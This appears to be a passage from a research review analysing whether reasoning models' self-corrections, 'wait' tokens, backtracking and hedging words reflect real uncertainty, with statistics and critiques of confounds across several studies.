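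Some of these corrections may be extraction errors. Human checkers accepted about 94% of the extracted candidates. When the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the program usually marks it wrong, and the trace then seems to contain a correction. The average gain was only about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points per model, so a few such mistakes could noticeably affect it.

A further experiment suggests that reasoning after the first candidate answer does improve accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell to 77.9%, below the 81.7% for first candidates in the full traces. The detector therefore probably stopped some traces before the model had reached an answer, so skipping reflection alone would probably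 lower average accuracy by less than 3.8 points.

Training a model on reasoning traces that include reflection mostly improves its first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces that ended at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens in each training set. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised the accuracy of their first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and the contribution of reflection by 0.3 points or less.

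Varying the share of training traces that contained a correction, from none to all, made no clear difference to how often the trained models corrected themselves. After a wrong candidate answer, their next candidate was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. So a model can learn to write reflections without getting much better at correcting itself, as one would expect if it had learned them partly as a style of writing.

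### A million traces and one misleading gap

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for something rarer than rechecking, a change of strategy partway through a trace. They trained three models with reinforcement learning and saved traces every 50 training steps. The smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, worked on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B worked only on mathematics. Altogether there were 1,043,200 traces.

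A trace counted as having a shift if it contained a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then rejected an earlier idea or changed its method. Doubtful cases counted as no shift, though automated judges can be unreliable. The shifts weren't entirely spontaneous, because the prompts told the models to try again if a check failed, and the crossword prompt included the words "Wait, we need to reconsider."

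Shifts occurred in 6.3% of all traces. In the smallest model, 2.6% of traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 16.4% of traces without one. This comparison pools three very different tasks, so it is weaker evidence against reconsidering than it appears.

Based on the per-task rates that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report, about 83% of this model's shifts came from Rush Hour. The model solved roughly one Rush Hour puzzle in 4,300 attempts, so those traces were almost certain to fail with or without a shift. If shifts had no relation to accuracy within any task, traces with a shift would still have been right only 5.1% of the time, compared with 16.2% for traces without one. The mix of tasks alone can therefore produce about 80% of the observed gap in accuracy.

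A fairer comparison uses traces from the same task, and preferably attempts at the same problem. The last column of this table comes from a regression that makes this same-problem comparison and adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Negative numbers mean that traces with a shift were less accurate.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right with a shift | Right without | Gap in points | Gap on the same problem |
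|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

In mathematics, the gap for the smallest model is larger than the pooled gap, but comparing answers to the same problem reduces it by more than half. The same comparison reduces the gap for Qwen 7B by more than three-quarters. Models are more likely both to change approach and to fail on hard problems, so comparing across problems makes shifts look worse than they are. The crossword result is in the opposite direction, but it could be due to chance.

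An appendix to the paper gives much smaller effects for individual lower temperatures, about one point or less in mathematics. Those figures match the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a shift, so they don't seem to be estimates for the same problem.

### Why the remaining gap doesn't show harm

Even on the same problem, some attempts go better than others. A model is more likely to change strategy after its first one leads to a contradiction or an impossible result, and such an attempt would probably have failed anyway.

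The simplified dot task described earlier shows how misleading it can be to compare trials with and without a reversal. All its trials are equally hard, and reversals raise accuracy from 88.1% to 88.9%. Yet only 63% of the trials with a reversal end in a correct choice, compared with 90% of those without one. Someone who saw only the last two figures might conclude that people should never reverse. The gap arises because reversals mostly follow errors, and not all of those reversals are corrections.

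The 750-token limit in the mathematics prompt may also have put shifts at a disadvantage, because a model that gives up on one method halfway through has little room left to finish another. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would need to take traces just before the model changes strategy, continue each one many times with and without the change, and compare the results.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a means of self-correction. Their data support the first claim better than the second, since a symptom of trouble can also be a partial remedy.

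They also tested for "aha moments" using a stricter definition. A sample qualified only if earlier versions of the model had almost always failed on the problem and rarely shifted, and if traces with a shift were right more often than traces overall. Fewer than 2% of samples qualified. Some of these may be luck, because the model made only eight attempts at each problem. In one example from the paper, the only attempt with a shift was also the only one with the right answer, which counts as a gain of 87.5 points.

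### Uncertainty and prompted second attempts

If written reconsiderations express uncertainty, shifts should be more common in uncertain traces. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested this using the average entropy of each trace and found no consistent pattern. When entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a shift were about twice as high in crosswords and 1.2 times as high in Rush Hour, but 0.58 times as high in mathematics. In the fifth of traces with the highest entropy, answers were not reliably better when the trace contained a shift.

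This is fairly weak evidence against the revised-uncertainty reading, because an average over the whole trace is a poor measure of the model's confidence in its answer just before it wrote "wait".

In another experiment, the researchers queried the model again after each attempt and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Accuracy rose by less than half a point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

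The gain in mathematics was the difference between 50,574 wrong answers that became right and 23,500 right answers that became wrong. Since the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, it corrected 23% of its errors and lost 23% of its correct answers. A model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones well should correct a larger share of its errors than it loses of its correct answers. When Gemma reviewed its short answers, it corrected about 18% of its errors and lost less than 1% of its correct answers. Comparing the correction and loss rates is a little unfair, because finding a right answer is harder than abandoning one.

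The larger models gave mixed results:

- Qwen 7B repaired 34% of its errors and lost 17% of its correct answers, so its accuracy rose from 55.1% to 61.1%.
- Llama 8B repaired 22% and lost 37%, and its accuracy fell from 44.2% to 40.0%.

Prompting a second attempt doesn't help every model. The gains are also hard to attribute to the word "wait", because the model got another round of reasoning as well as a hint that something was wrong. Replacing "wait" with a neutral sentence would help separate the two effects.

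The prompt helped most when the first attempt had high entropy. The gain was 15.4 points for the fifth of mathematics attempts with the highest entropy and 5.8 points for the rest. But the high-entropy attempts also had more errors to correct, since only 19.7% of them had been right, compared with 35.9% of the others. In the largest analysis, entropy did not reliably predict success after the researchers adjusted for the problem and for whether the first attempt was right. A smaller test with three versions of the cue did find such a link, so the matter is unsettled.

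### Early repairs and late bursts

These comparisons record only whether a trace contains a shift, not when or how often the model reconsiders. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined both timing and frequency in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They define a backtrack as a local reconsideration, such as withdrawing a conclusion, redoing a derivation or abandoning an approach.

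The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave every line of each trace a score for backtracking. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi counted the lines that scored above various thresholds and grouped backtracks into a burst when each began within 500 words of the one before. They had no human labels to check these scores against.

With a threshold between 20 and 40 out of 100, nearly every trace contained a backtrack. On the 2024 problems, backtracks appeared in at least 93% of traces that reached a correct answer and over 99% of those that reached a wrong one. The presence of a backtrack alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a trace will succeed.

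Correct and wrong traces differed more in when backtracks occurred and how they were grouped. In the last twentieth of a trace, backtracks made up 4% to 5% of lines in correct traces and 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Correct traces contained about 1.9 bursts of two or more backtracks, compared with about 4.7 in wrong traces. The difference was in the same direction in all 12 combinations of model and problem set that the paper lists, but it was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, where traces are shorter.

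The first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi take this as a sign that early repair is compatible with success. The result supports that, but it doesn't show that reconsidering sooner is better, because correct traces were also much shorter, with a median of 5,752 words compared with 14,898. Relative to length, the first backtrack came later in correct traces, roughly a third of the way through, compared with a fifth in wrong ones.

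Problem difficulty is a confounder here too. The main comparisons pool all the problems, and wrong traces come disproportionately from the hard ones, on which any model is likely to search longer. Measuring progress as a fraction of the trace adjusts for length but not for difficulty. Late bursts may simply occur because the model has not found a solution.

In the paper's filtering experiment, early backtracking was a poor predictor of whether an answer would be right. A rule that used only the first 2,000 words discarded 22% of the 2024 traces and 27% of the 2025 traces as likely failures. Of the traces it kept, 73.5% and 64.5% were right, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% of all traces, so the rule was hardly better than discarding traces at random. The rule helped more when it used the first 12,000 words, after which 79.4% and 69.3% of the remaining traces were right. But discarding every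 trace longer than 12,000 words did slightly better, at 80.6% and 71.7%.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

On mathematics problems, the share of traces with some reconsideration ranges from 1.5% in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results for Qwen 7B to nearly all in Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's. The studies differ in their models, permitted trace lengths and definitions of reconsideration. For example, a model that writes "wait", redoes a sum and gets the same result has backtracked by the looser definition but hasn't shifted by the stricter one, which requires a change of strategy.

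The definition also affects how harmful reconsideration appears. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro applied three definitions to the smallest model's mathematics traces at one temperature.

- Traces with any cue phrase made up 1.2% of the total and were 4 points less accurate than the rest.
- Traces with a shift according to GPT-4o made up 0.3% and were 14 points less accurate.
- Traces that met the strict "aha" definition made up 0.08% and were 28 points less accurate.

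The last gap results partly from the strict definition, which includes only problems the model had failed before. The rates also aren't very stable. For the same model and temperature, the main analysis gives a rate of 2.2% for shifts judged by GPT-4o. That is higher than the 1.2% for cue phrases, even though every shift has to contain a cue.

The rate for DeepSeek-R1 varies even more. With one trace per problem on Math500, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found shifts in 0.4% to 0.6% of traces. A fuller table, with eight traces per problem and more temperatures, gives 4.7% to 5.2%. At a rate of 5%, 500 traces would contain about 25 shifts, but the smaller samples each contained two or three, too few for chance to explain. The detector is described the same way for both, so the traces themselves probably differed, perhaps in where they were cut off.

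Neither figure reliably shows how R1 normally behaves. In the fuller table, its traces without a shift were right only 53% to 56% of the time, while Kang and colleagues found 98.4% accuracy on the same problems for a later version of R1. That version averaged about 2,200 tokens before its first candidate answer. If the 750-token limit also applied to R1, it would have cut off many traces before they reached an answer. The detector also kept only 4,096 characters of each trace, perhaps 1,000 tokens, so it would have missed most places where R1 reconsidered an answer it had already given.

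### Comparison with human reversals

Human reversals raise accuracy on average, while reasoning traces with a shift are usually less accurate than those without one. But Resulaj and colleagues compared people's first and final choices on the same trials, whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces that had a shift with traces that didn't. The second method would make even helpful human reversals look harmful.

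Kang and colleagues' comparison of first and final answers is much closer to the one used in human studies, and it gives a similar result. Average accuracy rose from the first answer to the final one in all eight models, though it fell on some individual problem sets, such as from 92.8% to 90.7% for one model on AMC.

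## Hedging words and stated confidence as signs of uncertainty

A reasoning model can express doubt by hedging in its trace ("maybe the answer is 12"), hedging in its final answer ("it is probably 12"), or giving a low confidence rating when asked. These signs can disagree, as when a model writes "perhaps" throughout its trace but then states its answer flatly and rates its confidence at 95%. So a finding about hedges in traces may not hold for hedges in answers or for ratings.

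### Calibration and discrimination

Ratings are the easiest to score, because they are numbers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It rates 50 answers at 90% confidence, and 35 of those are right. It rates the other 50 at 60%, and 25 are right. A well-calibrated model is right as often as its ratings imply. This one is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, which here is 0.15.

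Calibration is different from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which the AUC measures. The AUC in this example is 0.60. If the model lowered its two ratings to 70% and 50%, its calibration error would be zero and its AUC would still be 0.60. If it rated every answer at 60%, its calibration error would also be zero, but its AUC would be 0.50, which is no better than chance, so its ratings would be useless for finding errors.

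Researchers can measure the calibration error of a hedge such as "probably" only after deciding how much confidence it expresses. Most ask the simpler question of whether hedges are more common when the answer is wrong.

### Hedges inside traces

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4,428 mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder test that covers many subjects. They defined the hedging rate as the share of sentences in a trace with at least one hedge from a fixed list, such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that". For each common word, they also divided the accuracy of traces that contained it by the overall accuracy. The last column of the table gives this ratio for "guess".

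| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Correlation of hedging rate with accuracy | Relative accuracy with "guess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1, HLE | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HLE | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.76 |

More hedging went with lower accuracy in all four cases, but the link was weak. Even a correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether answers were right, and the −0.04 could be due to chance. The link may be weak partly because the list of hedges includes words like "should" and "would", which often express no doubt.

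Some individual words were better predictors. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "guess" on an Omni-MATH problem, it was right only about 30% of the time. "Stuck", "hard" and "complexity" also predicted wrong answers. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no word that reliably predicted a right answer. They tried a rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words, and scored it with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on HLE, while a cut-off on the model's own confidence rating scored 0.065 and 0.085. They seem to have chosen the words using all the traces, including those they tested the rule on, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

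Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, extended this work to seven reasoning models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. They compiled lists of hedges and of checking phrases, such as "let me check", for each model, and scored each trace by

number of hedges / (number of checking phrases + 1).

A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, and one with six hedges and no checks scores 6. This score predicted errors about as well as stated confidence did, with an average AUC of 0.751 compared with 0.745. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.790, so the score and stated confidence must contain partly different information.

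Traces with no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% overall. They made up a quarter of all traces, but the share ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For those two models and Grok 4.1 Fast, Pandey and colleagues had only the provider's summary of each trace, which may leave out hedges that the model wrote.

### Separating doubt from difficulty

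Vanhoyweghen and colleagues point out that people may simply use words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps" and "I'm stuck", more often when a problem is hard. A model that learned this from its training text could hedge on hard problems, and often get them wrong, without estimating its own chance of success.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Half the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right and hedges on 10%. The other half are hard, and it gets 30% right and hedges on 60%. Within each half, hedging is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Yet across all the questions, hedged traces are right 39% of the time and unhedged ones 72%.

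Several of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty plays a part. The median hedging rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on HLE. Their 25 worst words include "positions", "constraints", "combination" and "four", which express no doubt but are typical of counting problems. Both models did worst on Omni-MATH's discrete mathematics problems, which include counting problems. Length matters too, because a longer trace has more chances to contain any word. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points for every extra 1,000 words.

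Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong traces after adjusting for the problem, the model and the length of the trace. On a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters (p = 0.0007). Wang's list of hedges includes "wait", "actually" and "hmm", so this result concerns revision markers at least as much as hedges. On a relational reasoning task, wrong traces were distinguished by repetition instead, though each model made only five to eight errors there.

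Wang's result makes it less likely that difficulty fully explains the link between hedging and failure, but doesn't rule that out. Each model tried each puzzle once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. A puzzle that is unusually hard for one model could make that model both hedge more and fail more.

A better control would be to compare one model's right and wrong attempts at the same question, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did for changes of strategy. Any remaining link between hedging and wrong answers would have to come from differences between attempts, but those might be differences in the text rather than in the model's internal confidence. For example, a model may write "hmm" after running into a contradiction, whatever its internal confidence. Researchers would therefore also need to measure internal confidence just before each hedge and check whether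 it predicts the hedge better than the preceding text does.

They could also change how hard a question looks without changing its actual difficulty, for example by labelling an easy problem as an Olympiad problem. The Olmo trace described at the start gives some reason to expect an effect, since the model cited the problem's Olympiad origin when it expressed doubt about its correct answer of 107.

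Difficulty may also influence measures that don't rely on words. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured uncertainty along the reasoning traces of five small models and used this to predict whether answers were right, with an AUC of up to 0.807. Using only the first 300 tokens gave an AUC of up to 0.801. A model is unlikely to have solved a hard problem by then, so much of this signal may reflect how hard the question is for the model rather than how well the attempt is going.

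### Comparing the wording with internal confidence

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared wording and internal confidence directly, for seven models on five datasets. A separate model rated how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1. They estimated internal confidence in three ways:

- from token probabilities combined with activations, with some of the confidence carried over from earlier steps
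- from how concentrated the next-token probabilities were
- by restarting the trace just before a step ten times and counting how often the new text was consistent with the original step

If D is the decisiveness of a step and C its internal confidence, the match is 1 − |D − C|.

Gani and colleagues found that the models' wording often did not match their confidence, and that training a model to reason did not in itself improve the match. But the three estimates of confidence differed. When the model QwQ-32B worked on HLE, its average decisiveness was 0.545, while the estimates of its confidence were 0.820, 0.607 and 0.700, so its wording was far too cautious by the first estimate and nearly right by the second.

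The formula also doesn't measure whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence, which researchers need to know to decide between the revised-uncertainty and learned-style readings. Suppose a model's internal confidence alternates between 0.5 and 0.9. If the decisiveness of its wording is always 0.2 below its confidence, it follows every change and the model scores 0.8. The model also scores 0.8 if its decisiveness stays at 0.7 throughout.

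Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for phrases that predict a model's confidence in its final answer. They took reasoning traces from nine models on five multiple-choice datasets, added "So, the answer is" to each, and measured the probability of the chosen option. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, "perhaps" predicted lower confidence, but "wait" and "hmm" predicted higher confidence, possibly because a recheck often confirms the answer. The same phrase could predict higher confidence in one model and lower in another, so no single list of words will work for every model.

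Many of the phrases associated with low confidence described the topic of the question, such as "km upstream" and "selling price". The datasets mix arithmetic with reading comprehension, so the association partly reflected the type of question.

Ozaki and colleagues then told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Calibration error fell in seven of the nine models, and the researchers conclude that the phrases cause overconfidence. If so, telling the models to use the phrases should have increased the error, but it fell in five of the nine. In the Llama model, avoiding the phrases also cut accuracy from 62% to 25%. The new instructions probably changed much more than the models' wording.

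### Hedges in the final answer

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, a reader who knew this could still interpret the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. They asked the models for brief answers, with at most one hedge in any sentence where the model was uncertain.

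The model answered the same question several more times, and another model judged which of the new answers contradicted the original sentence. The model's internal confidence in that sentence was the share of new answers that did not contradict it, so three contradictions out of ten gave a confidence of 0.7. A hedge's meaning, for that model on that dataset, was the average confidence of all sentences containing it.

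The meaning was fairly stable within a dataset. When Liu and Cohan used it to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset, their predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When they applied it to a different dataset, the error was larger for every model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

Most models kept their hedges in a similar order across datasets, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more. But much of this agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. Without that marker, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models distinguish hedging from not hedging fairly consistently, but they don't consistently distinguish one hedge from another, such as "probably" from "possibly".

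In several models, the same hedge accompanied higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. One would expect this if the hedge had little meaning of its own and mostly reflected the model's average confidence on each dataset.

Whether a model hedges is also of limited use for finding errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Of the answers with a hedge, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of those without one, and hedging predicted errors with an AUC of only 0.56. Some questions left out information the models needed. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions but mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27.

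Pandey and colleagues found very different results for unhedged traces, 96.1% of which led to a right answer. The models and questions also differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to treat a confident final answer as if it came from a confident trace.

### Ratings after extended reasoning

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions on six datasets. Each model answered a question and then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count may be off, because the published tables give identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which is probably a copying error.

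On TriviaQA, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version. Better answers don't explain the improvement, because the two versions were right 72.7% and 71.8% of the time. Yoon and colleagues also stopped traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence rating. The reasoning models' ratings became steadily more accurate as the trace went on, although the share of questions they answered correctly changed little. So the models were mostly revising their confidence rather than reversing their answers.

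Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the trace mattered by having GPT-4.1 edit the Qwen reasoning model's traces and then asking the Qwen model for a new answer and rating.

| Trace the model could read | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUC | NonambigQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Hedges removed | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
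| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Without its hedges, the model became overconfident but could still separate right answers from wrong ones. So the hedges lowered its confidence ratings, but most of the information about which answers were right came from elsewhere. Even a hedge that the model wrote out of habit can therefore lower a later rating.

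Removing the alternatives did more damage. One likely reason is that the edited trace contained only the reasoning that supported the answer, and reading only one side of a case tends to cause overconfidence. Simply making the model reason for longer, by adding "Wait," to the end of its trace, did not reliably improve calibration.

Reasoning models can be better calibrated than ordinary models and still be poorly calibrated. The Qwen reasoning model rarely rated its confidence below 55%, which causes large calibration errors on questions it usually gets wrong. On HLE, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured calibration errors of 78.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 84.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the same scale, Yoon and colleagues' 0.042 would be 4.2%.

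### Confidence and the decision to commit

A model's confidence rating is supposed to estimate the chance that its answer is right. Kumaran tested whether the rating better reflects how ready the model is to stand by the answer. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what would come next. It then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". Monkeys make a similar choice when offered a sure bet, but in those experiments the choice itself is the measure of confidence. Kumaran measured confidence separately, so he could compare whether it better predicted the model's choice or the answer's correctness.

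Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. Its AUC was 0.16 higher for the decision on average across eight models, four datasets and several versions of the prompts, and it was higher in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. The log-probability of the chosen option predicted both about equally well.

Ratings can predict a model's decisions better than they predict its correctness even if they measure only the chance of being right. Suppose a model rates its answers as accurately as it can and withholds every answer it rates below 70%. Its ratings will predict perfectly which answers it withholds, but they will predict correctness less well, because some answers rated at 80% are wrong.

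Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability could explain and tested the remainder in the four non-reasoning models. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of the chance of being right, the remainder should have predicted nothing. It still predicted the decision (median AUC 0.64), but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4, a probe of activations recorded after the answer, but before the model had seen any request to decide, predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUC of 0.66.

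These results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, because ratings can depend on both correctness and readiness to commit. Kumaran's models also withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every case, so the decision to answer or withhold contained some information about correctness.

The evidence for a separate commitment signal is weaker for reasoning models. By the time such a model answers, it usually gives nearly all the probability to one option, so log-probability is a poor measure of the evidence for the answer. The model could also read its own trace both when it rated its confidence and when it decided whether to answer, so the same written hedges may have lowered the rating and made the model more likely to withhold its answer. Hiding the trace at one of the two stages would show how much the link between the rating and the decision depends on that shared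 text.

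## Where the word "wait" comes from in training

The sudden rise of "wait" in DeepSeek's zero-RL run suggested that reinforcement learning alone could make the word common. Later work mostly traces it to the text models learn from. That origin does not establish what "wait" means when a trained model writes it.

### The "aha moment" and the early replies

Partway through that training run, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It had squared both sides twice when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, ten reflective words, including "wait", "but" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

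Longer responses may explain part of this rise. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and responses became much longer. As Kou and colleagues point out, the developers didn't adjust their word counts for length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that R1-Zero's answers to competition mathematics questions were about eight times as long as its base model's. That could account for the whole rise in the ten words taken together, though the length and word-count figures come from different questions. It can't account for all of the rise in "wait", which started from almost nothing.

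Liu and colleagues also found a bias in the training method that encourages longer wrong answers. The method divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its number of tokens, so it penalizes each token less when the answer is long.

DeepSeek's developers write that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it held answers written by OpenAI's models. When Liu and colleagues gave this base model 500 mathematics questions, some of its responses already contained reflection. In one, it wrote "awkward silence" as a stage direction, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reflection didn't reliably help R1-Zero. On nearly half of the questions where it reflected in only some of its responses, those responses were no more accurate than the rest.

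*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-2 models. The researchers gave each checkpoint partial solutions with planted errors, added "Wait," at the end and let the model continue. In 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. One recovery is a low bar, but models with more pretraining also recovered from more errors, and they recovered from some even without the added "Wait,".

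These replies show that models have some ability to reconsider before reinforcement learning, but not where the word "wait" comes from. Liu and colleagues left it off their keyword list because it produced too many false positives, and the Essential AI researchers supplied the word themselves.

The full R1 model is no better evidence that the word arises spontaneously, because its developers partly designed its style. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces to sound more conversational, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's vivid reasoning style mainly to these choices.

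### Counting the word at each stage

Kou and colleagues counted every spelling of "wait" in 120 models' answers to Math500 problems and divided by the number of tokens. They considered the word nearly absent if its rate was below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, or one in 20,000. The table gives some of the main cases.

| Model | Training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
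|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
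| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught "wait" | Reinforcement learning | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

Eighteen of the zero-RL runs started from base models whose output lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points in these runs, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. Including runs whose published accuracy Kou and colleagues could not reproduce, the count is 22 of 23.

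The most direct comparison is between two models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained by zero-RL, wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The version fine-tuned on R1's traces wrote it more than three times in every thousand. Both ended up at about 90% accuracy, so a model can do well on these problems with or without the word. (The base scored only 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt format, so part of that model's gain came from learning the format.)

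A model that doesn't write "wait" may still reconsider. In Kou and colleagues' own zero-RL runs, "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it, and nearly all the sentences that opened with a revision marker from their list opened with "however". The counts don't show whether those sentences revised anything.

The exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. Its base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the base had a latent tendency to write the word, since Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. Nobody has confirmed that this data contained reasoning traces. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the same recipe stayed just below the threshold, at 0.04. Reinforcement learning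 can therefore lead a model to use a word its base almost never wrote, but General-Reasoner's rate was still less than a tenth of what is typical after fine-tuning on traces.

### How training text adds or removes it

Fourteen models started from base models that did not use "wait" and were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, some with reinforcement learning as well. Thirteen of them acquired the word, and the group's median rate was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, and wrote "wait" about 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues required a rate of 0.5 for this group but only 0.05 for zero-RL, so by the lower threshold all 14 models acquired the word.

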